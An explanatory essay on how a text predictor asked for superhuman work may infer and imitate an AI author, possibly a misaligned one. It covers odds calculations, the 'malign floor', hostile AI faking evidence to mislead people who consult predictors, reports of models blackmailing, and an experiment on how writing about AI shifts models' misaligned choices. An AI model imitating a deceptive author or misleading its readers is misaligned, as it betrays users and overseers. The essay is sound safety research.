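# Asking a text predictor for superhuman work: the risk of predicting a misaligned AI author

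## How a request for exceptional text can lead a predictor to write as an AI

A large language model assigns a probability to each way a text could continue. People increasingly want these models to produce work that no person could. A model that only predicts text responds to such a request by continuing the document as similar documents tend to continue, even if that continuation does the task badly. How those documents continue depends heavily on who writes them. If the prompt describes work beyond any human author, the most likely author is an AI system, and the model's best prediction is whatever such a system would write. That system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend and would reject.

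Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues on how people could safely use a very capable text predictor. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What a base model predicts

In pretraining, developers take a very large body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads, and adjust a model until it predicts each next piece of text well from what came before. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this narrow training produces broad ability. A model that continues a worked answer to 347 × 28 needs some procedure for multiplication, and one that continues a chess game needs the rules. Continuing a story takes something closer to psychology. The base model behind Claude Sonnet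 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete it, the model has to represent what each character knows and wants, and something about the story's unseen author.

A person's traits, values and style persist from document to document, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out, so a model that can infer them will better predict that person's next sentence in any kind of text. "Author inference" here means the model's implicit estimate of who or what wrote the text. The same paper treats it only as a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the people in their data.

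Hubinger and colleagues think a good predictor has to model more than authors, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to represent a writer's immediate environment in some detail and more distant parts of the world more crudely. To explain what such a model predicts, they borrow a thought experiment from Christiano and colleagues, in which a program predicts the images from a security camera in a vault with a diamond in it. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the images look the same as if nothing had been stolen. The program predicts what the camera will show, which can differ from what happens to the diamond.

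A language model's "camera" is the whole process that produces its training data. People write things, websites publish some of them, and developers scrape and filter the result and split it into tokens. A base model learns to predict the data this process produces, including any text written by AI systems.

### What a prompt does

Conditioning a predictor means giving it text, labels or further training so that it predicts only what would go with them. The most common way to do this is with a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as an observation that certain words appeared in the data. The predictor infers which states of the world would most probably have led to those words, and continues the text from those states. Their example of inferring backward is that if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday.

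The quality of the backward step depends on the predictor's information. Suppose a prompt reports that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little data on him may infer that he moved home to be near his family. A model that has data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area has to infer another cause, perhaps an earthquake. The paper describes this process as a network of hidden states from which the model deduces the most likely text. It offers the network as a way to think about prediction, and nobody has shown that models work this way internally.

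This explains why simply asking for brilliant work often fails. The same researchers gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). The output began with the claim that there is no single solution, then described in general terms what work on one might involve. This is a rather good prediction, since an article with that title written at the time would not have contained a solution either.

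So a user who wants exceptional work has to put stronger evidence into the prompt, such as a credible publisher, a technical commentary or expert endorsements. This evidence narrows the range of authors who could have produced the document, but it consists only of observations, so it cannot establish that a human wrote the next page. Even if the page has a human name on it, an AI system could have put the name there.

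### The proposal to predict only human work

Hubinger and colleagues concluded from this that the predictor should be used to predict the most useful work humans would produce, and never its own work or another AI's. For example, a user might show it a researcher starting a project and ask for the write-up from a year later. To produce the write-up, the predictor has to estimate what the researcher did during that year, so the user gets a year of research from one prompt. Hubinger and colleagues hoped this would produce human-level and slightly superhuman results, and called it the safest known way to get them.

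The rule rests on the assumption that the range of things humans write, including rare and unusual humans, is fairly safe to draw from. It makes no such assumption about AI systems, which may have been built badly and may be hostile. Self-prediction is a further problem because anything the model outputs is then a correct prediction of its own output, so its training no longer constrains the result. The rule also excludes a common way of using base models, in which the user sets up a dialogue and the model fills in the lines after the label "AI:".

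A predictor can write as an AI even when the prompt doesn't say the author is one. The researchers gave text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a short, bland essay about job losses, misuse and the need to stay informed. When they then had it complete "This article was written by", it wrote "an AI writer". They took this to mean that the model by that point put most of its probability on an AI having generated the essay.

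This evidence is thin, mostly for reasons found in the researchers' own footnotes. When the sentence about authorship came straight after the heading, with no essay in between, the model completed it with the name Sophia. Adding the essay may have changed the model's estimate of the author because the essay resembled machine output, as author inference predicts. But a line about authorship at the foot of an article may also be more common on articles by AI systems. Text-davinci-002 was also not a pure base model. OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, which could have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. On a later attempt, the researchers got different outputs, even at the setting that is supposed to make the model always choose the most likely continuation. A single transcript like this illustrates what the inference would look like, but not how often a model makes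 it.

Their chess example is firmer because it depends only on who can play that well. Suppose a prompt introduces the record of an exceptionally strong game. In 1990 the most likely players were outstanding humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a chess engine. The same prompt therefore implies a different author depending on the date, even though it never mentions one.

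A predictor can also come to expect an AI author for other kinds of exceptional writing, for two reasons. As AI systems publish more, they account for a larger share of all documents, so the base rate of AI authorship rises. As they improve, high quality becomes evidence of an AI author. A short probability calculation can show how much these two changes together shift the odds.

### From an AI author to a hostile one

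A chess engine is a harmless author, and many other AI systems would be too. The 2023 paper illustrates the dangerous case with requests for text that is unlikely under any explanation, such as a document, dated one year from now, that presents a full solution to the alignment problem. Human researchers are unlikely to find a solution in a year. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI already exists and has written a false solution to manipulate its readers. The predictor has to weigh these two explanations against each other, and the more extraordinary the document, the less likely the human explanation becomes relative to the AI one.

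This can happen even if the training data contains nothing written by a hostile superintelligence. The predictor only has to give some probability to such a system existing, and people have written a great deal about that possibility. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AI was unlikely to arise in it anyway. Used carelessly, the method therefore doesn't lower the overall risk.

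Even a weak model may be unsafe if it imitates a malign author. They compare it to an alignment researcher of ordinary ability who tries as hard as possible to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and they suggest that hundreds of such people could pose a serious threat. A weak model imitates the hostile author less well, but its text is still directed at that author's goals, which may include misleading the reader.

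It is less clear how much harm a poor imitation can do. Hubinger returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He writes that even a very weak model can try to produce what a superintelligent AI would output, but will do it very badly. He thinks the misaligned behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, mostly copies AIs from fiction and is easy to spot. He expects this to change as models improve, because a more capable predictor can better imitate a superintelligence, including one that hides its aims. If he is right, a weak predictor's mistakes are a useful warning, but a stronger predictor that doesn't make them could still be imitating a misaligned AI.

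### Where the predictor view stops fitting

Researchers disagree about how well the word "predictor" describes a language model. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives to their own view, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics, an agent pursuing a proxy goal such as grammatical sentences, or a deceptive agent seeking power. Hubinger thinks the evidence has favoured the predictor view for base models. In early 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. He lowered this to 1–5% in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, on the grounds that scaled-up pretraining has kept producing predictors rather than agents. These estimates are the judgement of one researcher, who helped make the original argument.

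The case is weaker after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant with a fixed manner and rules. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model adept at predicting what one character, the Assistant, would say. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether there is more to the model than this. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the underlying model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the "operating system" view holds that the model only runs a simulation and any goals belong to the character inside it. Marks and colleagues do not commit to either view.

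One experiment counts against the idea that a post-trained model is a pure predictor. In it, a user offers two tasks, a harmless dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completes the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It chose the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%, as a predictor should for a fair coin. Outside the conversation format, however, post-trained models still behave much like base models. For example, when given only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a code notebook and continued the file.

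*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are the ones generating a text, while base models cannot.

Most of the systems that people use in 2026 are post-trained assistants, which write as an AI by design. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule from Anthropic's published constitution that forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. A request for brilliant work cannot switch such a system from a human author to an AI author, because it already writes as an AI. It is still an open question which sort of AI it has learned to write as, and researchers study this with experiments on AI personas.

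The problem in its original form therefore applies most directly to base models and to systems that developers choose to keep as predictors because they consider prediction a simpler and safer training goal. Base models still matter more widely because, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* notes, developers still build chatbots on top of them, and most of what a chatbot knows about the world comes from the predictive stage of training.

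### The steps in order

The way the failure arises suggests what order to work in when trying to get strong results from a predictor, or when judging whether someone else got them safely.

1. Estimate how likely the request is to imply an AI author.
2. Estimate how likely that AI author is to be misaligned, since a harmless one may be acceptable.
3. Measure how much of the training data machines wrote, because the first estimate depends on it.
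4. Test whether the model can tell machine text from human text. A model that cannot do so has little basis for switching authors.
5. Remove machine-written text from the training data, as far as the available tools can find it.
6. Label the remaining documents with their source, date and kind of author, so that a prompt can ask for human work explicitly.
7. Word the request so that particular people or institutions could plausibly have met it.
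8. If no single author could have done the whole task, split it into parts that a human could have done.
9. If some part is still beyond any human author, decide whether to use a different method or to leave that part alone.

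## Estimating how likely a request is to imply an AI author

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough estimate of how likely a request is to imply an AI author. It is simplest with odds, which divide the probability of one explanation by the probability of its rival. If an AI has a 20% chance of being the author and a person has 80%, the odds of an AI author are 0.25. For a prompt that describes work of a certain quality, the rule is:

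odds of an AI author = (share of documents by AI ÷ share by people) × likelihood ratio of the quality

The base rate comes from the shares of AI-written and human-written documents among documents of the requested kind. The likelihood ratio is the fraction of AI-written documents that are this good, divided by the fraction of human-written documents that are. The probability of an AI author is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

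Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems wrote 24% of the documents of some kind. The base-rate odds are then 0.24 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.32. Suppose also that 1 in 100 of the human documents is as good as the prompt describes, and 1 in 10 of the AI ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, the odds come to about 3.2, and the probability of an AI author is 76%. If AI systems had written only 1% of the documents, the same request would give odds of about 0.1 and a probability of 9%. Other illustrative values give these probabilities of an AI author:

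| Share of documents by AI | Likelihood ratio 0.1 | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 24% | 3% | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

An AI becomes the more likely author once the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of human-written documents per AI-written document. That number is 99 when AI systems wrote 1% of the documents and just over 3 when they wrote 24%.

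Growth in machine text raises the base rate. An increase from 1% to 24% multiplies the odds of an AI author by about 31, whatever quality the user asks for. Better AI systems also raise the likelihood ratio. If half of the AI documents met the standard instead of 1 in 10, the ratio would be 50, and the probability of an AI author at a 24% share would rise from 76% to 94%.

The ratio can also be below 1. In the chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was evidence of a human player, because the best humans still beat the machines. Today, asking for excellence in any kind of work at which AI systems are weaker than the best people likewise makes a human author more likely. So a user has to estimate the ratio separately for each field and re-estimate it as systems improve.

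The ratio also depends on how much users ask for. If they raise the standard until only 1 in 10,000 human documents meets it, while 1 in 100 AI documents does, the ratio is 100. Then, even if AI systems wrote only 1% of all the documents, one that meets the standard is about as likely to have an AI author as a human one.

The relevant base rate is the predictor's own implicit estimate of how much text is written by AI, which it learned from its training data. If developers removed most machine-written text before training, that estimate could be well below the true share on the web. A future date in the prompt raises the estimate, since a good predictor would expect more AI authors by then.

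### Too good for a person, or written like a machine

A predictor might infer an AI author because the work is too good for a person, or because the text reads like a machine wrote it. Either inference can occur without the other. The first depends on what the prompt describes, so it can occur before the model writes anything. The second depends on features of the text itself, and a mediocre page can trigger it.

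The transcript in which text-davinci-002 credited its essay to "an AI writer" is at most evidence of the style inference. Any student could have written the bland essay, so its quality hardly favoured an AI over a person. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the credit to the AI-written articles the model had seen, especially articles about AI, so their explanation concerns the base rate for one topic, not quality. Even if we take the transcript at face value, it doesn't show that a request for brilliant work makes a predictor switch to an AI author. That claim rests on the chess argument, which concerns what a good predictor ought to do.

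A model can begin to infer from style, partway through a document, that the author is an AI. A language model normally takes its own earlier output as input when it writes, so evidence about the author accumulates. Hubinger and colleagues think this causes problems if a model is better at recognising its own text than at producing text that passes for real. They expect recognition to be easier, because some things are easier to check than to make. For example, multiplying two large primes to check an answer is easy, but finding them from their product can be practically impossible.

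As a rough example, suppose a page of the model's own prose is five times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. With a 24% machine share, the page raises the probability of an AI author to 61%. If the prompt also asks for work with a quality ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 50 and the probability rises to 94%. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if style and quality are independent once we know whether the author is a person or a machine. That is doubtful, since good AI systems may write less like typical ones.

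The two inferences also point to different AI authors. Text that reads like a machine wrote it suggests an AI like those that produced the machine text in the training data, which will often be older and weaker than the model doing the predicting. Some critics in forum discussions of the proposal expect the practical problem to be that a strong model might drop to the level of GPT-3.5 when it works out that it is writing as an AI. That would waste the model's abilities more than it would be dangerous. A request for superhuman work instead suggests an AI strong enough to do it. If no such system has published anything, the predictor has to extrapolate what one would write.

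### The malign floor

For extreme requests, the probability that that strong AI is hostile needs a separate calculation. One way to reduce the risk is to describe a world in which nobody builds powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that limit the prediction to the very near future, or that report the destruction of chip factories, a collapse in AI investment or a catastrophic solar flare. Such prompts can lower the probability that someone builds a hostile AI later, but they can't lower the probability that one already exists, and the predictor's estimate of that probability is called the malign floor.

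The derivation starts from the fact that a prompt only contains observations. Suppose a hostile superintelligence already exists and wants to mislead people who consult predictors. It could fake the articles, dates and endorsements that a prompt reports. If it also knows what those people look for, it can arrange for exactly that to appear. The observation is then nearly certain given that the AI exists, so the joint probability of the AI and the observation is roughly the probability of the AI alone. The rival explanation is that people really did the work, and its probability is the chance that they would have. Leaving other explanations aside:

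probability of a hostile author = malign floor ÷ (malign floor + probability of the human route)

Suppose the probability of a misaligned AI author has a floor of 1 in 10,000. If the probability that a human produced the work is 1 in 100,000, the misaligned AI explanation accounts for 91% of the combined probability. If the human probability is 1 in 100, it accounts for 1%. The two explanations are equally likely when the human probability equals the floor, so a user should avoid asking for work whose human probability is below the floor.

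The derivation assumes that a hostile AI would almost certainly produce the observation. But not every hostile AI would care about fooling people who use predictors, and one that did might not know what they would ask. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the floor by the probability that a hostile AI would produce the observation. If only 1 in 10 such systems would, the effective floor in the first example is 1 in 100,000, and the two explanations are equally likely.

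Describing a disaster in the prompt also makes the human explanation less likely, because the disaster has to happen too. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a catastrophe that halts AI development, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to the surviving researchers then producing what the user wants. The human explanation then has a probability of 1 in a million. If the predictor gives a minimum probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI having faked the report, the hostile explanation is about 99% likely by comparison. The catastrophe keeps new AI systems out of the predicted world, but it also makes it more likely that the whole story is fake.

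All of these probabilities are the model's, and the user's may differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that understands international politics very well and rates a major nuclear war as far less likely than its users do. A prompt about such a war could then fall below the floor without anyone noticing. They suggest asking the model for its probabilities in advance, which should work for future events but is harder for imaginary versions of the present. They also think the floor could be quite high by the time anyone builds a predictor this capable, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have privately built.

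### Hostile AI that nobody has seen, now or later

A predictor can predict a hostile AI author even if its training data contains no example of one. Text that people could hardly have produced raises the probability it gives to such an author. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect predictions of hostile superintelligences before any real ones exist.

This is right, but a higher probability can still be low. In the example where the human route has a probability of 1 in 100, the prompt raises the probability of the hostile explanation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the human explanation is still far more likely. The probability rises only if the observation is more likely in a world with a hostile AI, and a request for a bread recipe isn't.

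Asking for work written today instead of in the future can make a hostile AI author more likely, even though fewer powerful AI systems exist now. Suppose a user asks for a full solution to the alignment problem written twenty years from now. The predictor might assign a 1 in 10 chance that a hostile AI has faked one by then and a 1 in 20 chance that people have found one, which makes the hostile explanation 67% likely. If the user asks for the same document written today, the chance that a hostile AI has faked one might fall to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that people have found a solution might be 1 in a million, which makes the hostile explanation 99% likely. The hostile explanation becomes more likely in this example because moving to the present lowers the chance of a human solution much more than the chance of a hostile fake.

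For a more modest request, predicting the present can be the better choice. If people today have a 1 in 50 chance of producing the work, a floor of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters. Hubinger and colleagues don't take a position on whether predicting the present or the future is safer overall.

### Jokes, overclaims and stronger prompts

A grand title most often belongs to a document that doesn't live up to it, and comparing only a hostile AI with a human success leaves out this case. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would also suit an April Fools' post. A model might even treat the request as a prompt written to extract a prediction, since its training data probably contain such prompts, and continue by extending the prompt.

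Suppose these harmless explanations together have a probability of 1 in 100, a hostile AI has 1 in 10,000, and a genuine human solution has 1 in 100,000. Then the hostile AI accounts for only about 1% of the total probability, and the genuine solution for about 0.1%. Nearly every output would be safe and useless, like the general remarks text-davinci-003 wrote under the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem".

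Hubinger and colleagues class this as a minor challenge and propose solving it with more observations. The prompt could report the textbook online on several different days, none of them 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews, reliable news coverage and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. This evidence rules out jokes and overclaims but, by the argument for the floor, doesn't make a hostile AI less likely if that AI can fake all of it. If the additions cut the harmless explanations from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million and leave the other two unchanged, the probability of the hostile explanation rises from 1% to 90%. The extra observations that make the prompt work therefore also make it dangerous, which may be the calculation's most practical lesson.

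*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier forum post by james.lucassen, is less pessimistic. It rates the risk of a manipulative simulation as "currently very low", referring to the models of its time, and suggests accepting some of that risk to reduce more likely failures, such as running out of time. In the comments, lucassen and Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers behind the 2023 paper, agreed on the rule of thumb of using the least specific condition that works, so that it shifts the odds as little as possible. Because the rule came from a toy example, lucassen wanted something more rigorous before giving up on more elaborate conditions.

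### Whether real models weigh explanations this way

All of this assumes that a model treats a prompt as evidence and weighs possible explanations for it. A real model might do something simpler and continue in the nearest familiar style. If asked for a brilliant proof, it would write something that looks like a published proof without inferring who could have found it.

The limited evidence on GPT-3.5 leans towards the simpler account. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, as expected of a model that takes into account when its data ended. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to years with no midterms, and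 a report of snow in New York dated July. A model that can't connect snow with the month is unlikely to be comparing the probability of a secret superintelligence with that of a research breakthrough.

GPT-3.5 also tended to write as a present-day person even when explicitly told to write from the future, for instance by using "today" for the actual present. The researchers originally included an example in which a future date improved the output, but removed it when further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

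These are informal tests on models that are several generations old, and newer models would probably notice the July snow. Hubinger and colleagues think that having some model of the world and updating it on observations is simple, and that better models just do it more accurately. The calculation applies as long as a model's outputs are roughly what they would be if it multiplied odds internally, whether or not it does.

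The predictor's estimate is probably more trustworthy for ordinary requests than for extraordinary ones. Training corrects a predictor whenever it misjudges a common kind of document, which strongly pushes it to learn which kinds of text machines usually write. But training doesn't correct it for giving 1 in 1,000 to an event that deserves 1 in 100,000 if the difference never affects how well it predicts a document. The floor calculation depends entirely on such small probabilities, and a model might greatly overestimate or underestimate them.

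The model could instead explain impossibly good research by inferring a world where the whole field is further along. Hubinger and colleagues accept this in a footnote and say it would limit how improbable the predicted scenario gets, and so how strange the predictions get. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world where alignment research is decades ahead, and 1 in 10 to the requested document appearing there. The probability of the human explanation then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000, and a hostile explanation with probability 1 in 10,000 falls from 91% of the total to just under half.

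Recent training data contains plenty of evidence that research is not decades ahead. Hubinger and colleagues suggest filtering out the information that makes the scenario implausible, but this helps only if the model doesn't learn to predict the filter instead. They raise a similar problem for invented pasts. If a model has data up to 2022 and the prompt reports a nuclear war in 2020, the model might treat the war as real, but it might also treat the report as fiction or as a sign that a superintelligence has tampered with the record.

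Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained to imitate people would very probably not wipe out humanity, because no person has ever gained total control over everyone else, and a system that did so would be a poor imitation. They reject an argument close to the second floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A predictor might give some probability to its data coming from a simulation run by an intelligence that wants to influence it, and no prompt can rule this out, since anything in the prompt could also appear in the simulation.

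Cohen and Hutter reply that the intelligence in such a story is unnecessary. If it picks worlds to imitate because they are important and easy to exploit, it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world of that kind. A predictor that favors simple explanations should therefore leave out the intelligence. Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the explanation with the intelligence really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

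This is a good reply to the simulation story but a weaker one to the malign floor, where the hostile AI is part of the ordinary world. Supposing that some laboratory has built one requires no extra layer of reality. That may still be very unlikely, but the human explanation for the requested document is very unlikely too, so simplicity doesn't settle which is more likely.

Cohen and Hutter's reply to another scenario is more relevant. In that scenario, an imitator comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story to the point of takeover. They answer that "people on Earth wrote this" is a better explanation because it is true, unless the prompt deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the imitator is predicting a human novelist, who doesn't know how to take over the world and so can't write a plan that would work. If a predictor attributes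 superhuman work to a person imagining an AI, the same limit applies and the output should be mostly harmless. But the argument assumes that people wrote the training data. Once machines have written a sizeable share of it, "a person wrote this" is no longer reliably true, and a real AI becomes a possible author.

Forum critics of the conditioning approach raise the more basic objection that it is hard to know what a model has inferred from a prompt. The safety case depends on the user knowing which author and which world the model is predicting. In practice, people try several prompts and keep whichever gives the best-looking output. The critics say the method then offers little over ordinary training on human ratings, because the user is again selecting for results without knowing what produces them.

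## Estimating how likely that AI author is to be misaligned

To estimate the risk of predicting a misaligned AI author, a user multiplies the chance that the author is an AI by the chance that such an author would be misaligned. If an AI author is 76% likely and 1 in 1,000 such authors is misaligned, the risk is below 0.1%. If 1 in 3 is misaligned, it is about 25%.

The second number is the probability that the predictor itself assigns to an AI author being misaligned, which it learns from the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for a closely related quantity, which is how likely a base model is to behave well or badly when a prompt gives it a character to play.

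### Ordinary assistants and stronger systems

Most of the machine-written text in a predictor's training data comes from ordinary assistants that people asked for summaries, adverts or code. If the predictor infers an author of that kind, the author is probably harmless. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says the choice between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of a median human would be a close call.

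But an ordinary assistant may not be the most likely AI author when the request is hard. Suppose that much stronger systems wrote 1 in 10,000 AI documents and always meet the standard a prompt describes, while ordinary assistants wrote the rest. If 1 in 10 of the assistants' documents meets that standard, strong systems wrote only 0.1% of the AI documents that qualify. If only 1 in 100,000 does, strong systems wrote 91% of them.

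The risk then depends on what share of strong systems the predictor expects to be misaligned. If it expects 1 in 100, the probability of a misaligned AI author is about 0.9%, rising to about 9% at 1 in 10 and about 45% at 1 in 2. A large amount of harmless machine text in the data is therefore reassuring about ordinary requests but gives little reassurance about superhuman ones.

A predictor has few or no documents by AI systems that outperform people in every area, so it has to extrapolate. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes this point about assistants trained far beyond present abilities. Its author asks what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", using nonsense words because a much more capable system would face choices about things that no present-day character has a view on. The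 training data can't show what a good character would do about them.

The training data contains a lot of writing about powerful AI, much of it about takeover and deceit. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to test a filter. Of these, 230 were about misaligned AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and naturally occurring examples of well-behaved AI were rare. Most of the documents came from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections on AI safety, so the count describes writing about powerful AI rather than the web as a whole. A commenter on the forum post suggests that a model might also draw on writing about humans, such as accounts of slaves revolting against their masters.

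Researchers disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence is a character that a model could play. A critic who replied to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that such a system's behaviour is barely present in the training data. The critic says it would take a lot of selection to get a model to guess at that behaviour, and that the guess would more likely be incoherent and clever-sounding than truly superintelligent.

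Hubinger agreed that a literal prediction of a future superintelligence would take a lot of optimisation, but he expects developers to apply a lot. He also expects the misaligned characters that models draw on to become scarier gradually.

The critic's point about selection is weaker for a predictor, because a prompt that describes work beyond any person is already a strong form of selection. The point about incoherence is more convincing, at least while predictors are weak. The good record of current assistants isn't conclusive. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says the field is still on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

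A base model has no fixed character to carry over to superhuman work, and it infers an author afresh from each prompt. An assistant may be different. The commenter on the forum post doesn't expect an assistant's character to change suddenly when it becomes superhuman, because the motives that post-training reinforced would mostly persist, which is plausible.

### Why a hostile AI might publish more

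So far the calculation has assumed that aligned and misaligned systems publish equally often. But a hostile AI has an extra reason to put text where a predictor will learn from it or predict that it exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a future hostile superintelligence would only have to publish alignment research that would manipulate people if a present-day predictor showed it to them. A model that predicted this would output its best guess at that research now.

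In the case above, 1 in 10 strong systems is misaligned. If each misaligned system publishes ten times as many suitable documents as an aligned one, the probability of a misaligned author rises from 9% to 50%.

The real factor may be much smaller than ten, because a hostile AI might not care about people who use predictors, or might not know what they would ask for. A strong but harmless system would also publish a lot, since its users would want others to read the results. A hostile AI's extra incentive to publish matters most for requests such as alignment research, where misleading the reader could help it directly.

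The inferred author could also be another predictor. If the prompt shows a great deal of research appearing overnight, a model may correctly infer that a predictor like itself produced it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this is still dangerous, because the model may not expect the most likely such predictor to be aligned. They also describe chains of predictors, each predicting the next, in which the last one predicts an AI with goals of its own. The first predictor's output then depends on that AI's goals.

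### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues warn that predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AI was unlikely anyway. This assumes that the predictor is accurate about the coming years, so the AI authors it predicts are as aligned as the systems developers will actually build. The user still gets useful work sooner if those systems will be aligned, but gets no help in avoiding a future where they are misaligned.

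A real predictor's expectations about AI come from text, which can make them too pessimistic or too optimistic. If novels and warnings have made it too pessimistic, it might write as a hostile AI even though the AI systems people go on to build would be aligned. If it is too optimistic, its output could be safe even in a world where those systems would be misaligned, but the user would then be relying on a mistake that nobody had checked.

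The argument also applies only when an AI is the most likely author. If the prompt describes work that people would probably have produced, the output resembles human work, regardless of what future AI systems are like.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting an AI author and writing the prompt to make an aligned one more likely. For example, the prompt could include a report that all the major laboratories had adopted a safer way of building AI. This requires the user to know which method to name, and anyone who knew a safe method could build the system directly. However, a prompt can describe conditions that the real world lacks, such as closer coordination between laboratories. It can also include an announcement by developers that a technique has succeeded, without a detailed explanation of how it works.

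The effect of such an announcement depends on the predictor's prior probability that the technique works. Suppose developers would announce success 90% of the time if the technique worked and 30% of the time if it didn't, either by mistake or because an AI had deceived them. A predictor that started at 50% would move to 75% after the announcement. One that started at 1% would move only to about 3%, leaving a 97% chance that the announcement resulted from a mistake or deception.

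Each added report also makes the whole scene less probable, and so closer to the malign floor. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this approach mostly as a backstop in case prompts meant to exclude AI authors fail.

### An experiment on what models learn from text about AI

Because the alignment prior matters so much, it would help to know how strongly text about AI affects it. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that writing about misaligned AI could make later models misaligned. Tice and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, tested it by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

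Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with longer and better documents. The midtraining data included multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the later test. Only the material about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model saw the web text as it was.
- The filtered model saw the same text without most of its discussion of AI.
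- The third model saw the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- The fourth saw the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar situations and chooses the aligned action.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens in the last two conditions. They included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. For the filtered model, the team used a word list to remove any document that named an AI laboratory or a fictional villain such as Skynet, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, including a podcast transcript and an article about the ethics of military AI. The team replaced the flagged documents with copies of other documents.

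The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option is always tempting because it would help with many goals, for example by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources.

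The base models' prompts began by telling the model that it was an AI. The team averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from the textbook, so those questions show whether an effect extends beyond situations the model had read about.

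The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The figures after post-training are for prompts that contain only instructions on how to answer.

| Training data | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
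| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Ordinary web text about AI seems to make a base model expect worse behaviour from an AI, since removing that text from the training data lowered the share of misaligned answers by 14 percentage points on the main questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding misaligned documents had a small effect on the main questions and none on the held-out ones. Adding aligned documents had by far the largest effect, so developers could use them as a remedy.

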